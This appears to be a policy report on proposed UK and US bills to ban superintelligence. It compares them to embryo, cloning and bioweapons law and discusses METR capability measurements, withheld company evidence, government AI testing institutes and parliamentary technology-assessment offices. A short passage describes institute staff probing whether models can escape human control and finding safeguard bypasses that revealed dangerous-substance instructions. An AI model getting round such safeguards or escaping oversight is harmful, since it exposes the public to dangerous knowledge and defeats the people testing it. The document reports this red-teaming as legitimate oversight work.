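So the draft would stop companies from moving only their computers abroad, but they could still move everything. That is a serious weakness in a British law, because leading AI companies already have most of their staff and computers elsewhere. Leaving the United States would be much harder, because they would have to replace enormous data centres and persuade thousands of people to emigrate. The bigger problem for an American ban, as Castro pointed out, is that China already has strong AI companies.

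### The duty to seek a treaty

Both bills would require the government to seek an international solution. Under clause 32 of the British draft, the Home Secretary "must seek to secure" a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, along with limits on its precursors. The agreement should include inspections, let other countries join later, and allow members to take measures to induce outsiders to join. Those measures could presumably include trade restrictions.

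Clause 33 would require the Home Secretary to convene or co-convene at least one ministerial meeting in each half of the year. Officials would have to engage with the other members of Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Home Secretary would choose which other governments to engage, and could therefore comply without speaking to China.

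Clause 34 would require the government's emergency plans to cover a superintelligence built outside the UK, so ControlAI clearly did not expect a domestic ban to be enough. The annual report under clause 35 would cover the global supply of AI chips, attempts to evade the law across borders, and progress towards a treaty. The first report would also have to set out Britain's negotiating objectives, but because it would cover the first 12 months after the act passes, MPs might wait more than a year to see them.

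No statute can make other countries agree, and a British court would be very reluctant to judge whether a minister had negotiated hard enough. A Home Secretary who disliked the policy could hold two token meetings a year and report that talks were continuing. The reports would still give MPs regular chances to ask why nothing had happened.

The American bill has a shorter provision that, according to Sanders and Casar, would make it US policy to use international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". Congress has little power to make a president negotiate, and a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators who vote on it. Export controls are more practical because American companies design most of the best AI chips. If Congress banned superintelligence at home, the controls could also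 make it harder for American companies to rebuild their labs abroad.

### Is a domestic law a useful first step?

Miotti, whose group also advised on the American bill, has conceded that a national law does not stop someone else from building superintelligence. Only international agreements can do that, he said, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. He wants the United States to combine its ban with bilateral agreements, and Sobel sees his bill as a way to start talks.

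The best reason to legislate first is credibility. A government that asks others to stop while its own companies continue development appears to want to protect their lead. A domestic law would also give negotiators a text to work from, with definitions and inspection powers that other governments could criticise.

A country that has already banned superintelligence has less to offer other countries in exchange for banning it too. A country could avoid this by passing a law that takes effect only when other countries pass one too, or that lapses if they refuse, but neither bill does this.

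If Sobel is right that nobody would control a superintelligence, building one first would lead to disaster, not to the "strategic advantage" Castro describes. This answers Castro well on superintelligence itself, but much less well on precursors. A model that is excellent at finding security holes is valuable to an intelligence service long before anyone loses control of it. The American bill would forbid American labs from keeping such a model while Chinese labs went on improving theirs. Castro's objection therefore applies mainly to the part of the bill that would affect current AI systems.

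### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

In a UN speech, Trump rejected global control of AI and compared warnings about the technology to warnings about climate change. Just before the speech, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. Neither the United States nor China signed the call.

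China's public position is more encouraging, but vague. At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. That is compatible with banning superintelligence, but equally with building it and claiming to control it. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on AI's dangers the same month, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded by criticising "fearmongering", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026).

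Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The channel could matter if American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, because Washington would need a way to assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But an investor pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is not clear what counts as an incident or who would answer the call. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

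The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety, while Trump repeated his opposition to global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is more specific than anything they agreed in September, but it covers only military use and doesn't limit what companies may build.

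Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The ban bill's sponsors also want to use export controls, and China would probably object again. Xi said in July that no single country should dominate AI. While American labs keep racing, Chinese officials have good reason to see the controls as an attempt to hold China back. An American ban would make it easier to present the controls as a safety measure.

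Burnham's best opportunity is Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but he would be asking governments for tighter control of AI a year after they endorsed principles that favour less. The newsletter article *A Look At The Facts* reports that in early September 2026 all the G20's members, including Britain and China, endorsed the American "Carolina Principles", which discourage new regulators specifically for AI. The principles are not binding, and they allow new rules in "truly novel circumstances", which would surely include superintelligence.

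António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also wants an agreement by late 2027. On 23 November he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Like Burnham's Manchester Compact, the framework would set rules for managing AI rather than impose a ban. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence, admitted that the political will for such a treaty did not yet exist.

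### Embryos and clones

Countries have acted alone on a controversial technology before. In Britain, Mary Warnock's inquiry into embryo research, which ran from 1982 to 1984, recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on research using human embryos. At about 15 days, the first sign of the body's layout appears, a groove called the primitive streak, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins. The limit was chosen partly because of this biology, and a limit in days is easy to check.

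In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 for the second reading of a private member's bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research completely. Its opponents used up the available time, and the bill failed. Five years later the government brought in its own bill, and MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created an authority to license and inspect laboratories, and made keeping an embryo past the limit a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

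The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab then spread without a treaty, through laws or guidelines in at least a dozen countries. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos growing for 12 or 13 days, far longer than anyone had before. Both stopped before day 14, though no federal law required the New York team to. This is the best evidence that one country's rule can influence scientists elsewhere.

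The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab restricted scientists very little at first. Once it did, many wanted to change it, and in 2021 the main international society for stem cell research dropped its own prohibition on exceeding it. A ban on superintelligence would also restrict AI companies very little at first if nobody can build it yet, but limits on precursors would cost them money from the first day.

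The 1990 Act also gave scientists a legal way to continue, which neither ban bill offers to anyone who wants to build superintelligence. Researchers sometimes move to escape restrictions. In 2001 Roger Pedersen, a leading American stem cell scientist, left San Francisco for Cambridge while Washington politicians argued over whether to fund his field. Britain gained from clear rules that allowed the work. If it banned AI research that other countries permitted, it would probably lose researchers in the same way.

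Britain's law on human cloning is closer to an outright ban. After scientists near Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, British ministers believed that the 1990 Act already covered human cloning. In November 2001 a High Court judge disagreed, because the Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. Less than three weeks later, Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Senior judges later decided that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos after all. Parliament could act so quickly because the government wanted the law and almost everyone agreed on the forbidden act, which took one sentence to describe. Sobel has neither government support nor an agreed act to forbid that is so easy to describe.

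Congress never passed a cloning ban, even though hardly any members wanted cloned babies. The House voted for one in 2001, by 265 to 162, and again in 2003. Both bills would also have banned cloning embryos for medical research. Senators disagreed about whether a ban should cover research, and neither side would vote for the other's version. UN members had the same disagreement. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but after four years the General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, which Britain opposed because it also covered research.

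Sanders and Casar risk repeating this mistake. Far more people would support a ban on superintelligence than a ban on every model that can hack or speed up research, so combining the two in one bill could lose votes for the superintelligence ban. However, Casar's narrower bill would still ban automated AI research, the precursor that matters most to the companies, so dropping the other precursors might not win many more votes.

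Although Congress did not pass a ban on human cloning, nobody is known to have cloned a baby in the United States or anywhere else. The laws that do exist are not the only reason. The scientists who made Dolly needed 277 attempts to get one live lamb, and few parents or investors would accept those odds with a child. Companies expect to make a great deal of money from more capable AI, so stopping them would depend much more on the law.

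### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are a better comparison for the argument about rivals, because governments wanted them for war. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Britain had already proposed a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, with the Soviet Union as a member. Supporters of a national ban can cite this as a strong example of one country stopping first and others agreeing to follow.

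The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit biological weapons on its own territory. Britain passed the Biological Weapons Act in 1974, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Congress did not pass a similar law until 1990. ControlAI's draft resembles these laws, but the biological weapons laws implemented a treaty that governments had already negotiated, whereas Britain would be passing its AI law in the hope of getting a treaty.

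The Soviet Union began violating the Biological Weapons Convention almost immediately. It built a huge secret programme, partly inside an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. The convention has never had a system of inspections.

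American and British leaders could live with that risk because they had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon thought he could do without the biological weapons he gave up. Trump believes he cannot do without superintelligence, so he would need far better proof of Chinese compliance than Nixon had of Soviet compliance. Sobel would point out that the people who died in Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens, and that a country that secretly built superintelligence would also endanger itself. But that danger deters a government only if it believes the warning, and even belief may not be enough, since Soviet officials ran their anthrax program knowing that anthrax was deadly.

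Inspectors might find AI projects easier to detect than biological weapons, at least for now, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is harder to hide than a weapons laboratory inside a vaccine factory. It would be harder to decide what the people inside the data centre were allowed to do. The convention permits work on dangerous germs for protective or peaceful purposes, so inspectors could look for things that only a weapon needs, such as bomblets or far more anthrax than vaccine research requires. Almost every AI company says its purposes are peaceful, and many of them mean it. ControlAI's draft rightly makes no exception for good intentions, because a superintelligence built to cure cancer could be as hard to control as one built for war. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what a model can do, and the company that built it would usually know far more about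 that than they did.

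## Why legislators and governments know less than AI developers

Both the legislators who would have to pass a ban and the inspectors who would enforce it know less about AI than its developers. One reason is that AI models change faster than parliaments legislate. AI companies also hold most of the decisive evidence, and they can offer higher pay than governments to the people who understand it.

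### What can change during a two-year inquiry

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change its course cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A technology also keeps changing while legislators are still writing the rules for it, which lawyers call the "pacing problem".

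The ban bills face Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology becomes harder to control by the time its harms are known. Parliament could ban superintelligence now without taking any product off the market, but MPs would have to rely on predictions of the harm. They have much better evidence about AI hacking because it has already happened, but companies now sell the models that can do it.

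The best-known measure of how fast AI is changing is METR's time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. So a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster.

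In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

| Period | Growth | What 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|
| From the introduction of Sobel's bill to its planned second reading (66 days) | 1.5-fold | 41 hours |
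| Six months | 3-fold | About two working weeks |
| One year | 10-fold | Nearly seven working weeks |
| Two years | 100-fold | About 16 months of full-time work |

Clause 13 of ControlAI's draft bill requires an assessment that the Home Secretary would have to review within six months. The assessment would have to explain which threats the precautions address, how each precaution reduces the risk, and why together they are adequate without restricting more than necessary. By the time a review was due, the best models' time horizon could have tripled while MPs were still relying on the old explanation. The Home Secretary could review the assessment sooner, but someone would have to notice that it was out of date.

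Mary Warnock's inquiry into embryo research took about two years. The field moved slowly enough for the evidence to stay current, but an AI inquiry that gathered evidence in its first few months might have to gather it all again before reporting.

### What the time horizon leaves out

A 100-fold increase in time horizon does not make a model 100 times as intelligent or as dangerous. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Time horizon is therefore useful for judging progress in hacking, which both bills restrict, but not in manipulation, which the British draft also restricts.

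Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Even on software, a model that succeeds half the time can't replace someone whose mistakes would have serious consequences.

The individual figures are imprecise. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the plausible range was from under 2 hours to over 20. One reason is that long tasks are expensive to test on people. In a separate update, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. As late as May, its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, so even specialists were having trouble keeping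 up with the models.

The rate of growth is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Even so, if the true doubling time were 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months, growth over two years would be anywhere from 67-fold to 170-fold. At the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025, it would be only 11-fold. Any of these growth rates would be awkward for a two-year inquiry, but the faster ones would be more urgent for Parliament.

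The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that people use these figures to predict what AI can do in real work, where it does much worse. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of a few hours at most on OpenAI's own work, far below 27 hours. AI is particularly weak at judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

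Naam is right that the chart overstates what AI can do in an ordinary office. But OpenAI's figure for success on real research tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March to 46%. Parliament usually takes much longer than that to pass a law, and the doubling is a better figure for an MP to remember than 27 hours.

### Evidence that companies can withhold

Even a faster legislature would need facts about AI, and many of the important ones are inside the companies. METR's assessment, which found that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, shows how much outsiders can learn when a company gives them access. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says METR spent 11 weeks working with internal test scores, data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviews with the people who build them. METR also saw results for three models better than any that the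 public had seen.

The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The three internal models made that argument untenable. A parliamentary inquiry that relied on published results could therefore have misjudged the pace of progress through no fault of its own.

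Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the confidential information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a decent reason, and people who want to slow the race should be especially sympathetic to it. The agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what they are taking on trust.

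The redactions make even a simple disagreement hard to settle. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the published test scores fit a speed-up of only about 1.4 times, because one of the models came from an unusually large training run. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main part. Ord may be right about the scores and METR may still be right overall, but legislators and most experts can't check.

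A company's published statements can also be accurate but not very informative. Anthropic's threshold for extra precautions is AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it reported that progress had sped up by "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that the factor was 1.97. A member of Congress who read only the August report would not have known how close the company was to the threshold.

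Other published assessments have had weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, a survey about how Anthropic used its models had too few responses and imprecise questions. METR also objected that earlier research had shown how badly people answer surveys of this kind. A legislator might have noticed the small sample, but probably would not have known about the earlier research.

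Companies do not always withhold this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot in early 2026. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI has also argued that the law should require AI labs to publish signs that AI is speeding up their research. Until there is such a law, each company can choose which figures to publish and can stop publishing any that become embarrassing.

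METR is also a fragile substitute for a public authority. It has about 30 staff and relies mainly on private philanthropy, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. It takes no money from the major AI companies but accepts free computing credits from them. It can examine their internal data only if they agree.

### Who can afford the experts

Members of Congress have earned $174,000 a year since 2009, and the ordinary federal pay scale has a maximum a little below $200,000. Leading AI companies advertise research jobs with base salaries above $300,000 and usually offer shares as well.

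The gap in access to AI may be even wider than the gap in pay. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which would add up to a member of Congress's annual salary in about 73 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, which would reach that salary in about eight working days. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models, but a legislator's office would not.

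Legislators also have to spread their staff across every other subject. A member of the House of Representatives can employ up to 18 permanent staff, many of whom work in the district and help constituents with problems such as delayed benefits. An MP has a much smaller team with the same mix of duties. Committees can specialise more, but the 11 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee must cover all four of those subjects.

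The effects are sometimes visible in debates. In June 2026 a peer told the House of Lords that Donald Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from everyone except US citizens. Another peer understood that American companies had lost access too, and the minister agreed with him, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These were some of the peers most interested in AI, and they were discussing one of the biggest AI stories of the year. This is only one exchange, but members who have to spend a debate establishing what happened have less time to discuss what to do about it.

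### What the testing institutes can do

Governments have tried to close the gap by hiring their own experts. Britain set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023 as a research organisation inside a government department. The institute lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the Prime Minister on AI and previously led a team at OpenAI.

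The institute's staff test whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons, attack computer systems, or escape human control. They also try to get round the safeguards that companies build into their models, and tell the companies what they find. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and has attracted very good people despite paying less than the private sector. AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted its testing software.

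But the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it. Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

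British ministers lobbied Washington, and in October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models after all. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal by the Trump administration. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute is the best-funded body of its kind, yet it can lose its main source of information because of a decision in another country.

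A British law could help by making government access to a model a condition of selling it in Britain. It would help less with models that American companies use only internally, which are often the most capable.

Testing also gives the institute no control over what happens next. In the June debate, a peer said the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that could reveal instructions for making dangerous substances. Anthropic had released Fable anyway, the peer said, and the institute should have the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister replied that sector regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks. A year earlier, Clark (2025), then a technology minister, had given MPs much the same answer in *AI Security Institute*. In the Commons in May, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's testing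 had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief.

### Putting the American institute into law

The American equivalent, CAISI, has an even weaker legal position. The Commerce Department created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI in 2025. Congress has never passed a law establishing it, so a commerce secretary could probably close it.

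The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 discussion draft, would establish CAISI by law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, with extra income from fees. CAISI could pay technical experts more than the federal scale allows, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, and it often provides less than it has authorised.

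CAISI would evaluate AI systems, write voluntary standards and license independent auditors. Every AI developer with more than $500 million in revenue and a sufficiently advanced model would have to hire a licensed auditor and give it enough access to check the company's safety plans. Developers would also have to report serious safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Federal officials would therefore learn about an incident like the one in July from a mandatory report instead of a company's announcement.

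Supporters of strict regulation have reason to dislike the draft because it would override, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at how companies develop AI models. If the auditors were too lenient with the companies paying them, states could not compensate with their own rules. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill avoids that risk by putting the Department of Energy in charge of testing, but the department would have to recruit many of the same scarce experts.

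### How much reaches legislators

Legislators do not automatically learn what the government knows about AI. When an MP asked how ministers were monitoring progress towards superintelligence, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the AI Security Institute builds evidence "so the government is equipped to understand" the risks. He did not mention Parliament. On 29 November 2026, the institute's directors set out their views in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). MPs could read the letter because Downing Street chose to publish it the next day, the same day Burnham answered questions from the Liaison Committee.

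Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to American models on a wide scale, and when Narayan announced that it was testing the latest generation, he did not list all of the models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. When MPs asked, Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, explaining which models it had and had not tested. The detailed results are much harder for a committee to get.

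There are good reasons to keep some of those results secret. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help criminals before the company could fix the weakness, and companies would share less if they expected the information to become public. The institute does publish a good deal, including a report on trends in the most capable models. But a minister who opposes a ban can see all the evidence, while the MPs proposing one can see only the published part, so they can easily reach different conclusions even if the minister is honest.

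Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio leads the large group of experts who write it. The report summarises what researchers know about advanced AI and where they disagree, without recommending policies. Members of Congress and MPs can therefore start from the same facts, whichever side they take on a ban.

The International AI Safety Report comes out once a year. Its leaders conceded in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that this was too slow, and they began publishing shorter updates between editions. The report's experts also have to rely mostly on public evidence, which even the companies may find inconclusive. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help someone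 make a biological or chemical weapon. The experts could tell legislators about that uncertainty but could not resolve it.

### Do legislators need to understand the technology?

Some people think legislators need good judgement and institutions they can trust to handle the details, rather than technical knowledge of their own. Legislators pass laws on medicines and aircraft without being able to design either. British legislators followed a philosopher's advice on embryo research, and the resulting rules lasted for decades.

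Engineers have no special authority to decide whether to accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for faster medical research, because that is not a technical question. Technical training would not end the argument about superintelligence either, because people who have spent their careers in AI disagree about it. Some of the worst mistakes in the British draft, such as the misplaced immunity for whistleblowers, are ordinary legal errors that a careful lawyer could spot without knowing how a model works.

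But a drug company must give the regulator its trial results, and the regulator can refuse to let it sell the drug. MPs can therefore safely leave the chemistry to the regulator. The AI Security Institute depends on AI developers' goodwill for its evidence and lacks the power to act on it.

Legislators also need to know enough to recognise a bad answer, which they can learn from a few good briefings without a degree in computer science. Someone who has never seen a model excel at mathematics and then fail at routine freelance work might not think to ask how a court would count "most domains".

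The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) shows that generalists can identify what a government needs to know about AI. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, five of which concern information: access to models, independent checks of safety claims, evidence before release, incident reporting, and whistleblower protection. Its members did not need to know how to train a model to see that the government was relying too much on what companies chose to tell it. If ministers filled those gaps, most of the new information would go to a regulator or a government department, so MPs would still need their own advisers to tell them whether ministers were drawing the right conclusions from it.

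## Technology assessment offices in European and other parliaments

More than 20 parliaments, mostly in Europe, have an office or committee that does technology assessment for them, which is the organised study of a technology's likely effects and of what policymakers could do about them. A good assessment covers what a technology can do, who would gain or lose from it, what researchers don't yet know, and which laws might help. The people who write it should not work for ministers or for the companies that sell the technology.

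Several of these offices have published work on AI, but none appears to have studied a ban on superintelligence. In April 2026, the French office heard a request for an international ban on dangerous AI capabilities.

### From a topic to a debate

The German Bundestag holds a formal consultation to choose what its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) studies. In spring 2026 the chair of the research committee, Karl Lauterbach, asked all the parliamentary groups and specialist committees for topics. They proposed about 50. A panel of rapporteurs, one from each parliamentary group, made a first selection. On 24 June the committee approved 12 studies, which TAB is to finish by the end of 2027.

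In France, a committee or the governing bureau of either chamber can ask the parliamentary office for a study, and the office can also choose a subject itself. At Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), staff authors and the head of the office decide which topics to cover, sometimes after talking to parliamentary colleagues and the board, according to POST's *Editorial policy*. A British MP who wanted a study of superintelligence would therefore mainly have to persuade the head of POST, while a German party would need the support of rival parties.

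The offices differ in who does the research. TAB's researchers write the reports but pay outside experts for some of the analysis. At POST, staff advisers and visiting fellows read the literature and interview people in universities, industry, government and charities. An intern who blogged about the work in Bang Science's *POST Archive* researched and produced a briefing during a three-month placement in 2017. In France, deputies and senators question experts personally.

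Whoever picks the experts strongly influences the result. At the French office's public hearing on AI on 2 April 2026, Daniel Andler, a philosopher on its scientific council, warned that everyone in the room was interested in AI and supported its development (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 222*, 2026). He said that inviting people who understood nothing about AI would have been counterproductive, but that the participants were all trying to convince themselves that AI would work and that progress was inevitable.

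Most offices then have someone check the draft. According to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, POST sends its briefings to specialists in government departments, universities, companies and nonprofits. An AI company could therefore comment on a briefing about its own products, but it could not insist on changes, because POST's authors and its head decide the content. In Germany the rapporteurs must reach a consensus on accepting a report, and in France the members of the office vote on it.

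The published versions are short, because members have little time to read. POST's main product is a four-page briefing called a POSTnote. TAB publishes a long report for its bigger projects, with a four-page summary in German and English. The French office also writes four-page notes. A recent one had 14 more pages of references, and the office's chairman doubted many people would read them.

Getting a study into a debate is the least certain step, since nobody has to act on it. House of Commons Library's *Open Day* (2025) describes POST as primarily supporting the select committees of both Houses, and a committee can ask it for advice at any stage of an inquiry. POST also organises seminars for parliamentarians. TAB presents its findings to the research committee. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2026) lists a TAB study on that committee's agenda in March 2026, alongside a party's motion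 and two government reports. French members can use what they have learned when they speak in their own chamber.

### Who runs the offices

According to EPTA's *Organisational rules*, parliaments have organised technology assessment through a permanent committee of members, a unit within the parliamentary administration, or an independent institution with a mandate to advise parliament. The table shows eight European offices and one from outside Europe.

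| Office | Founded | Who is in charge | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPECST (France) | 1983 | Deputies and senators | The members, helped by staff |
| Rathenau Institute (Netherlands) | 1986 | Its own board | Its own researchers |
| STOA (European Parliament) | 1987 | A panel of MEPs | Mostly outside contractors |
| POST (UK) | 1989 | Its head, with a board of parliamentarians, outside experts and officials | Staff advisers and fellows |
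| TAB (Germany) | 1990 | The Bundestag's research committee | A research institute under contract |
| TA-SWISS (Switzerland) | 1992 | The Swiss academies of sciences | Outside research teams |
| Norwegian Board of Technology | 1999 | A board appointed by the government | A small staff with expert groups |
| National Assembly Research Service (South Korea) | 2007 | The National Assembly | Its own staff |
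| Oficina C (Spain) | 2021 | The Congress of Deputies and the national science foundation | Its own staff, who interview scientists |

The French Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices (OPECST) gives legislators the biggest role. Two or three members from different parties, and usually from both chambers, act as rapporteurs. They run the hearings, agree on a text and present it to their colleagues, so at least a few members learn the subject well. The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) also consists of politicians, but they mostly commission studies from others, on topics ranging from fishing technologies to mental privacy (ERA Portal Austria, *STOA publishes annual report for 2024*, 2025).

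POST is much smaller than its reputation suggests. It began with charitable funding, and Parliament adopted it in 1992 and made it permanent in 2001. In 2012, POST told a group of physicists that it had a director, six full-time staff and around 20 fellows a year, and published 20 to 30 briefings and reports annually. The fellows made it possible for so few employees to cover all of science. But because fellows are temporary, the person who wrote a briefing has often left by the time an MP has a question about it, though the permanent advisers remain.

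The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs TAB with help from two other research organisations, and TAB's staff do not work for the Bundestag. According to *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung*, published by the Bundestag, parliamentary rules allow the work to be given to a scientific institution outside the Bundestag's administration, and in 1990 the Bundestag gave a fixed-term contract to the institute's predecessor, a research centre in Karlsruhe. The institute has to apply again each time a contract ends. The latest contract period began in 2023.

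The Spanish office is the newest in the table. The leadership of the Congress of Deputies chooses the subjects of its reports, and its staff interview many scientists for each one. South Korea's National Assembly Research Service is much broader and answers questions from individual members on every area of policy, including technology. A member there can get an answer about AI without winning a vote, but the reply may not get the outside review that a published assessment would.

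### Asking the public

The Dutch, Swiss and Norwegian offices brief politicians and also try to involve the public. They learned much of this from the Danish Board of Technology, which began holding "consensus conferences" in 1987. At each conference, about 15 ordinary citizens spent two weekends learning about a subject, then questioned experts in public for a day or two and wrote their own recommendations. The Swiss office, TA-SWISS, adapted the method in the late 1990s for subjects such as genetically modified food.

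This method suits superintelligence fairly well, because how much risk to accept is not a technical question. A well-run panel would also give legislators better evidence of public opinion than a poll, because its members would have heard both sides before answering. But 15 people cannot represent a country, and they depend on whoever chooses their reading and witnesses. They also could not tell a minister whether an inspector could detect a secret training run.

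### The network, and how Denmark dropped out

The offices belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which they set up in 1990 to exchange methods and findings. It had 25 member institutions in June 2025, according to TAB's *EPTA Directors' Meeting in Angers, France* (2025). The members hold a conference each year, usually in the parliament of the country holding the presidency, and write a joint report with a chapter from each participating country. Through the network, a small office can use another's study instead of doing its own.

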